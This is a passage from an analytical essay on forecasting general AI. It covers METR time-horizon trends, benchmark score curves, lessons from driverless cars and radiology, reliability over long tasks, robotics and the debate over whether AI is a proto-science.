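AI might also become able to do long tasks sooner than the trend suggests, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Cotra (2026) observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well, and they nearly always have to divide one that takes several years. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by working in teams, with some agents assigning and tracking the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people who understand the whole project do their own part better, and dividing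 a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

Cotra's forecasts show that the pace is hard to judge even from inside METR. In January 2026, her median guess for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks, so in March she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is far closer to her January forecast than to her March one, though the new tasks are harder and the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

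Even a work-year horizon on software would not amount to general AI. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's would be three years behind at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined, but it could only examine fields where performance can be measured.

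### Work that no program can mark

A program can mark METR's tasks, so they are easy to train for, as proofs are. The November update therefore also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

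Even here, METR reports some progress. It describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Verbal grades don't give a doubling time, so the extrapolation to 2,000 hours doesn't help predict when a model will be good at this work.

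*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites internal success rates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on the progress of training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records invalidate the usual extrapolations. He finds that time horizons at 80% success projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieve on the company's own research, and 41 times as long as those Google's models achieve on Google's research. His figures imply a horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

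The choice of 80% explains a good part of that gap. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work must be around two hours. This is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but at 3.6 months per doubling, the difference is little more than a year's progress. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026, which is more troubling for the extrapolation. If growth on real work is slower, the gap will widen and the delay will be longer than a year. But four months is a short record, and employees may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

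### Why scores follow S-curves

Success rates are a misleading measure of the speed of progress near 0% and 100%. A rise of one percentage point doubles the number of successes at 1% but barely changes it at 50%. Statisticians often use the log-odds instead, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%, and have no upper or lower limit. If they rise at a constant speed, the success rate follows an S-curve, staying near zero for a long time, climbing steeply through the middle and flattening out near 100%.

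METR's formula gives a reason to expect this shape. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × ln(*h*/*t*).

For tasks of a fixed length, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. If the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, the success rate on any fixed set of tasks therefore follows an S-curve. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, which implies about 0.6 units of log-odds per doubling. Raising the average success rate on tasks of one length from 10% to 90% requires 4.4 units, or a little over seven doublings. That takes about two years and two months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and over four years if it doubles every seven months.

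This formula doesn't fit the Remote Labor Index, because success there does not fall with the length of the project, but the index's scores can still illustrate the arithmetic. The score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, which raised the log-odds by 2.0 units, from −3.66 to −1.65. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the score would reach 50% about 7 months after the 16.1% result and 90% about 15 months after it, in the autumn of 2027. A straight line through the percentages would instead reach 50% after 20 months and 90% after more than 43.

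This is an illustration, not a forecast, because a curve drawn through only two points can't be tested against them. As late as March 2026 the best published score was 4.2%, so nearly three quarters of the rise in log-odds came in the last four months, partly because the agents had better working conditions. Some of the projects may also need an ability that is barely improving, in which case the curve would level off well below 100%.

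Scores on older benchmarks look roughly S-shaped, though the evidence is thin. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the record scores on several of them. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fit best for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For MMLU, though, it fit only slightly better than a straight line. For the programming test HumanEval, the best curve levelled off at 104%, which is an impossible score. With so few data points, estimating where an S-curve will level off is mostly guesswork until it has begun to flatten.

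### Benchmarks that began near zero

Lee traces the history of scores on the MMLU exam. When it appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores then rose slowly to about 90%, and companies stopped reporting them, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly. Its successor, Humanity's Last Exam, is a harder collection of expert questions. The best score on it rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

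François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure the ability to learn new skills, which is his criterion for general AI. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to figures from the ARC Prize organisation quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

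ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive worlds that come without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all of them and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, but that result is not comparable with the other two.

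Scores on FrontierMath rose about as much. *FrontierMath* (Glazer et al., 2024) reported that the leading models of November 2024 solved under 2% of the benchmark's research-level problems. Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a tier of still harder problems that Epoch AI added after the benchmark's launch.

The log-odds make the speeds comparable where both scores come from the same test:

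| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (March 2023) | about 0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | about 0.12 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) | about 0.25 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | about 0.37 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | at least 0.74 |

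Scores rose fastest on ARC-AGI-3, which started lowest, and slowest on MMLU, which started highest. In these cases, a low starting score did not mean a long wait. But five well-known benchmarks cannot establish a general rule, and the speeds differ by a factor of ten, so nobody could have predicted the wait for one test from the history of another.

### Were these benchmarks bound to fall?

A sceptic can object that such histories are a biased sample. Test designers want a benchmark that will distinguish between models over the next few years, so they have little reason to choose tasks that will stay out of reach for decades. They also need tasks that can be done on a computer and are cheap to mark. Kwa and colleagues note that designers often select questions because current models fail them, as was done for Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on these questions therefore start near zero, and even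 modest progress will raise them.

The objection is partly right. The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because its projects came from jobs that clients had paid for, not from a search for puzzles that AI would soon solve. Its score rose more slowly than those on the two ARC-AGI tests, as we would expect if famous benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress on paid work. But it did rise, and its designers had removed kinds of work that AI could already do. Selection can explain why AI solves benchmarks sooner than it learns to do the rest of human work, but not why scores also rose on tasks that weren't chosen for being nearly within reach.

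Developers may also train for the tests. Companies compete on SWE-bench Verified, an industry-standard set of real programming problems. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the time estimates for the easier problems are too low, which would exaggerate the growth, but tuning models to the benchmark would produce the same pattern. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's 98%.

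*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of how benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, casts doubt on how well keeping the questions secret protects a test. If leaked answers were the main reason for rising scores, private tests should stay useful for clearly longer than public ones. But secrecy doesn't stop a company from training on thousands of similar problems of its own.

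Whether that kind of training counts against a score depends on how far the skill carries over. In mathematics it has carried over a long way, since these models helped to find new proofs for which no answer key existed. How far it carries over elsewhere is less clear. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a program can check the answer. It saw no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools. Companies had not focused on that kind of work, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed a change.

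## Why has the last stretch taken so long in some fields?

Driverless cars are the strongest evidence that a long delay can follow an early success. They took about 25 years to get from their first long journeys to a service open to the public. By contrast, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

### Driverless cars

In 1995 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich sent a Mercedes to Denmark, and its computer did about 95% of the driving. The same year, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States while two researchers worked the pedals. Neither car was close to being a product, because a person had to be ready to take over at any moment.

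A decade later, progress looked very fast. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert. In March 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and all but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best 2004 entrant. Google hired several of the engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

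Confident forecasts followed, many of them for around 2020. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would have access to driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing services by 2021, and a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by then. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened on time. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

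By 2022 the self-driving car industry had spent around $100 billion, according to a McKinsey estimate that Bloomberg reported. Uber gave up its driverless unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Lyft sold its unit in 2021, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi development at the end of 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise.

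The technology kept improving while these firms quit. Companies that test in California must report how often a safety driver takes over from the computer. Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove about 1,200 miles between takeovers in the 2015 reports and about 30,000 in the 2020 reports, so the distance doubled roughly every 13 months. This figure is rough because companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted. Still, it suggests that a technology can improve exponentially for years and not be ready to sell.

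A car that needs help once every 1,200 miles will complete 99 out of 100 twelve-mile trips by itself, so it would look finished to most passengers. But a company giving half a million such rides a week would have 5,000 failures a week, some of them dangerous.

Human drivers also set a high standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. Waymo's cars covered roughly that distance only in 2026.

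On average, Waymo's cars now seem to be safer than human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Sataua also reports that they give more than half a million rides a week. In May 2024 they gave about 50,000, so the service grew about tenfold in two and a half years once the cars were reliable enough.

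The failures that remain can be strange. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but the state found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company then stopped freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

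Most licensed drivers know not to overtake a line of police cars. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many of them that a developer who has fixed the common failures still has a long list of uncommon ones. Whether Waymo's cars drive "at least as well" as a skilled human depends on whether the measure is their average crash rate or their worst mistakes.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. The *New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the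 analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He may have been nearly right about image analysis. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk.

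The radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, though a person still looked at every image.

Radiologists have kept their jobs for different reasons than taxi drivers have. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI makes readings cheaper, doctors may order more scans. Hospitals, insurers and regulators also decide how far a machine may act alone. Radiologists' continued employment is therefore weak evidence about how well AI reads scans, but it does show that AI can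 become good at the central task of a job long before it can do the whole job.

### How errors add up over a long task

A demonstration succeeds if the machine usually works, while a product may have to work nearly every time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple formula for this difference. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes that a human would need. Its chance of success is then

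*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon. *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If *T* is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, the longest task it can do with a success rate *p* is *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. For the 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80%, 23 minutes at 99%, and a little over two minutes at 99.9%. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the length by ten, and at the recent doubling time the horizon takes about a year to grow tenfold.

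The formula predicts somewhat longer 80% horizons than METR has measured. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured figure was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. But the formula makes the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues usually found it to be four to six times as long. At those ratios, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours. A later check by METR (2026) suggested that the measured 80% horizons should be perhaps 20% longer, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

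Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)ᵏ)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life formula. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. The value for humans was about 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted the correction and took 0.6 as typical of AI. A lower *k* means better results on very long tasks and worse results on short ones.

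For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the different curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life formula (*k* = 1) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve (*b* = 0.86) | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| Weibull curve (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

Hamilton found that the logistic and Weibull curves fit the data about equally well, because they differ mainly at very high and very low success rates, where there are few measurements. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

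It is also unclear whether the risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't determine this from METR's curve. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and averaging over them can make the risk seem to fall even if it is constant within each task. In simulated data where difficulty varied but the risk within each task was constant, the fitted *k* was 0.53, which would suggest a falling risk.

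Zhao then asked two AI models to carry out a short or a long series of steps, and compared their accuracy on the steps that both series began with. In all four experiments, the models did worse on these steps when the series was twice as long, largely because the longer tasks came with longer lists to read. In another study, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the risk of failure rose the longer agents worked. Whichever of these accounts is right, an agent with a horizon of several working days is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person minutes.

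This matters more when a failure does more harm. A programmer can run an agent's code, see that it doesn't work and try again, but a driverless car's mistake can kill someone.

### Why ten-minute tasks stay unautomated

In 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Part of his answer was that the models weren't reliable enough. The one-hour horizon fell to about 15 minutes if the model had to succeed 80% of the time, and to less than a minute at 99%. People also succeeded at only about half of METR's one-hour tasks. But Ho notes that many of them gave up out of boredom or because the pay rewarded moving on, so their results are weak evidence of how reliable they are in their jobs.

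He also pointed out that a horizon measured on software tasks may not apply to other work. A similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or even days, but nobody could have used that to predict when computers would do office work. Some work may have no useful horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left out of its main analysis benchmarks where the models' success hardly depended on how long the tasks took people. The half-life formula cannot explain failures on such tasks.

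Ho's other explanation was that models lacked context. He went through emails he had received and asked what an AI would need to know to answer them. It would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free to answer one about a job, and what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation to follow up on a project. Models could already write a plausible email, but giving them this information might mean recording people's conversations all day.

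Some of these obstacles delay automation without revealing much about AI's ability. Access to a calendar, for example, is easy to arrange. But an AI that cannot learn context by asking colleagues and remembering their answers, as new employees do, lacks an ability that general AI would need.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve abstract thought. Seeing and moving feel easy to people because most of the work is unconscious. Another reason machines find these skills harder is probably a shortage of training data. People have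 put enormous amounts of text online, but there is no comparable record of how their fingers move when they fold a shirt.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) clearly shows the paradox. The company gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and set them ten household and industrial tasks. A model could practise each task five times and keep its notes and code. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room and layout.

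OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

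Models built specifically for robots handle objects better, at least in favourable conditions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns images and instructions into movements. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, its success rate at closing the lid of a toolbox was 93%, up from 0% for an earlier model. The rate rose from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

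In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot succeeded 96% of the time at picking metal brackets out of bins and putting them in order. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not publish how many attempts the robot made or how long they took. A 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts, which would be a serious problem on a line that needs thousands of parts a day.

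Progress in robotics has recently become much faster. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares systems by their odds of outscoring a fixed older one on the same test. For two years the best system's odds doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. On tasks that need precision, the best system's odds did not measurably improve for a year, then rose 21-fold in three months.

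Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short time to infer a trend from. Performance is also still low. On one test with real robots, the best language model completed a tenth of the hardest tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that this share would reach nine tenths after a year at the recent pace, but only about a quarter after a year at the older pace.

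### When every ability is necessary

General AI can't exist until the slowest of the abilities it needs has been developed, so it can be unlikely by a given date even if each ability is likely to exist by then. Suppose it needs ten abilities, each with an independent 90% chance of existing by that date. The chance that all ten exist by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The effect on the expected wait can be large. If each of ten abilities has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, then any particular one has an even chance of arriving within three years. But it takes almost 12 years to reach an even chance of having all ten.

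This calculation depends on how general AI is defined. If an AI could lack any one of the ten abilities and still qualify, the chance of having general AI by the original date would be 74% instead of 35%. A definition that requires "virtually every task" allows some gaps, but an AI that could do no manual work would not meet it. If the definition covers only cognitive tasks, robots that can't load a dishwasher would not delay general AI.

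The weakest assumption is that the abilities arrive independently. If one method produced all ten at about the same time, the chance of having all of them by that date would be close to 90%. Language models are some evidence that this could happen, since a single kind of training has taught them to translate, write code and prove theorems, which researchers used to treat as separate problems. They now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking of robot systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. If that continues, the history of driverless cars, which companies developed largely as a separate technology, will be a poor guide to how long the remaining abilities take.

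The robot results do not yet show that general skill is enough. In the October 2026 test that 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes, four leading language models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised system at handling objects, such as opening doors or pouring. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, control robots much better than one would expect from their programming ability. Playground believes that their makers trained them specifically for robots. If so, the general method provided a good starting point, but the companies still had to work on this ability separately.

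Systems built with the same method can also share its weaknesses. Most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam came from visual perception, and agents on the Remote Labor Index often failed to notice visible faults in their own work. In the October robot test, all four language models did worse when the camera images were poor. If these failures have a common cause, one advance in machine vision could remove many of them at once, but they will all persist until someone makes it.

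## Is AI a proto-science?

Better machine vision can remove those failures only if somebody knows how to build it. The second premise of the argument from present difficulty is that AI researchers do not know what steps to take next. Critics who put this strongly call AI a proto-science, a field with working techniques but no agreed theory to explain them or to show what to try next.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the term "proto-science" for fields that produce testable results but do not yet advance steadily. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described how the study of light and of electricity began with rival schools that disagreed about the basics, so each author started again from the foundations and gathered facts almost at random. Eventually most researchers in a field adopted one achievement, such as Newton's work on optics, as a model, which Kuhn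 called a paradigm. Researchers who share a paradigm agree on which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution.

AI in 2026 only partly resembles a field before its first paradigm. The AI of the 1980s resembled one more closely, because some researchers wrote logical rules while others trained small neural networks. Now nearly all the companies that build frontier models train similar neural networks in similar ways and compete on the same benchmarks, much as Kuhn described research under a paradigm. But many researchers doubt that this shared method can lead to general AI, and a whole field can share a method that is wrong for its goal.

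The charge that AI is a proto-science therefore claims both that no theory explains why the methods work and that nobody knows which steps lead to general AI. Either claim could be true without the other.

### The comparison with alchemy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most famous early version of the charge. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited him to evaluate its AI programme under Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. He judged machine translation the field's clearest failure, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat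 the chess program that Simon had written with Newell and a colleague.

Dreyfus compared these researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. More effort would not have helped them, because chemical reactions cannot change one metal into another. Physicists later did it by altering the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus thought early success with logic and board games had similarly misled researchers into believing that all intelligence consists of definite steps that a digital computer can carry out. He expected significant progress on everyday language to require "computers of an entirely different sort".

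Newell and Simon attacked Dreyfus's paper vigorously, and the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Sixty years later, Dreyfus looks right about the programs of his day, since Simon's chess prediction took 40 years to come true. He looks wrong about the hardware, because today's language models run on digital computers and handle everyday language well. But his main target was hand-written rules, which these models don't follow.

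In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believing that the programs understood something. He proposed calling such a part "G0034" instead, so that its author would have to convince people that it implemented some piece of understanding. A year later Terry Winograd, another AI researcher, compared the field to alchemy in a more hopeful way. He wrote that researchers, like alchemists, were mixing substances to see what happened, but that the alchemists' experience had supplied the data from which chemistry grew.

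The comparison returned at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht had won an award for an older paper, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody could explain. A listener's notes in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017) include his complaint about "brittle optimization techniques" and his wish that the conference's "rigor police" would come back. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they thought of alchemy as a method that gets practical results and had not meant the word as an insult.

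*Google AI Expert* describes a later talk in which Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to find out which ones matter, and running basic sanity tests on the results. These are modest suggestions for better experiments in a field that already works.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the same week in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that in the history of technology, the working device has almost always come before the theory. He also compared sticking to methods that people understand to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from the same image.

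Dreyfus and Rahimi both called AI alchemy, but their complaints were nearly opposite. Dreyfus meant that its methods cannot reach the goal however long people work on them. Rahimi meant that the methods work but lack an explanation. Someone who argues that general AI is far away needs something close to Dreyfus's claim, but most of the evidence people cite supports Rahimi's.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

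In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute applies to AI the psychologist William James's 1892 remark that psychology was "only the hope of a science". She argues that researchers keep making overconfident predictions about general AI because they understand too little about intelligence, and she traces this to four fallacies.

The first is that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. People have called the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 "first steps" towards it. Stuart Dreyfus compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The objection is stronger against a chess program than against a language model, because one language model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and, clumsily, steer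 a robot. With hindsight, GPT-3 was a step towards the models of 2026 and Deep Blue probably was not, but in 2020 there was no agreed way to tell which systems were such steps.

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what people find easy will be easy for machines. Moravec's paradox contradicts this assumption. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports her, since models that help to settle famous conjectures still miscount coffee mugs.

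Her third fallacy extends McDermott's complaint about names to the names of benchmarks. She points out that a high score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset does not show a general ability to answer questions, because models can exploit statistical shortcuts in the test. The name Humanity's Last Exam is similarly misleading, since a model could score 100% on it and still fail most freelance projects.

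The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition, the view that human thought depends on having a body that moves, senses and feels. Later progress in AI has weakened this part of her case the most. Models without bodies now do original mathematics, so not all difficult reasoning requires a body. A body may still matter for the common-sense understanding of objects and space that these models lack.

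The four fallacies Mitchell describes would all make forecasts too optimistic. But if researchers have little idea what intelligence consists of, they could also overestimate how much is left to do, as Dreyfus did with language. Mitchell's evidence better supports the claim that confident forecasts are unreliable than the claim that general AI is far off.

### Is there a theory of why the methods work?

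Even optimists admit that there is little scientific theory of deep learning so far. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging, but they call present understanding "primitive". Engineers still train neural networks with methods they found largely by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work. The mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago.

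Theorists do have partial results. They can solve the mathematics of some simplified networks exactly, and these networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first. They can also describe how networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide. Engineers have learned from such results how to tune settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one, which saves a lot of expensive trial runs.

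One of the better-understood results concerns the learning rate, *η*, which controls how far each training step moves the network's adjustable numbers. Imagine the network's error as a valley with curvature *λ*, and let *x* be the distance from the bottom. A training step changes *x* to

(1 − *ηλ*) × *x*

If *ηλ* is below 2, the distance shrinks with each step. Above 2, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, so training should diverge once the curvature passes 2/*η*. In experiments where a network trains on all its data at every step, the curvature rises to about 2/*η* and then stays there. Theorists have worked out that it stops rising because overshooting pushes the network towards regions of lower curvature. They can explain the initial rise only for simplified networks.

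Simon and colleagues liken such findings to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which described observed regularities before anyone could explain them. They also point out that the developers of a neural network have an advantage over alchemists, because they can record every number in the network at every moment of training. The obstacle is that there are hundreds of billions of these numbers, and they all interact.

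Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a finished model, have run into the same obstacle. *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, opens with the admission that, with AI models, "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team mainly tried to change that by breaking models into parts people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team had largely turned to safety research likely to be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text is going better, but isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a main safeguard.

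Difficulty was only one reason for the change. Lindsey also cites the growing need to catch and explain misbehaviour by current models. But a year earlier, another leading interpretability team, at Google DeepMind, had also turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The company Goodfire is more hopeful. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's finding that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in parts of a model raises the model's error by only 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any moment, a model may be easier to analyse than most researchers assumed. Nobody outside the big companies can check whether this holds for their unpublished models.

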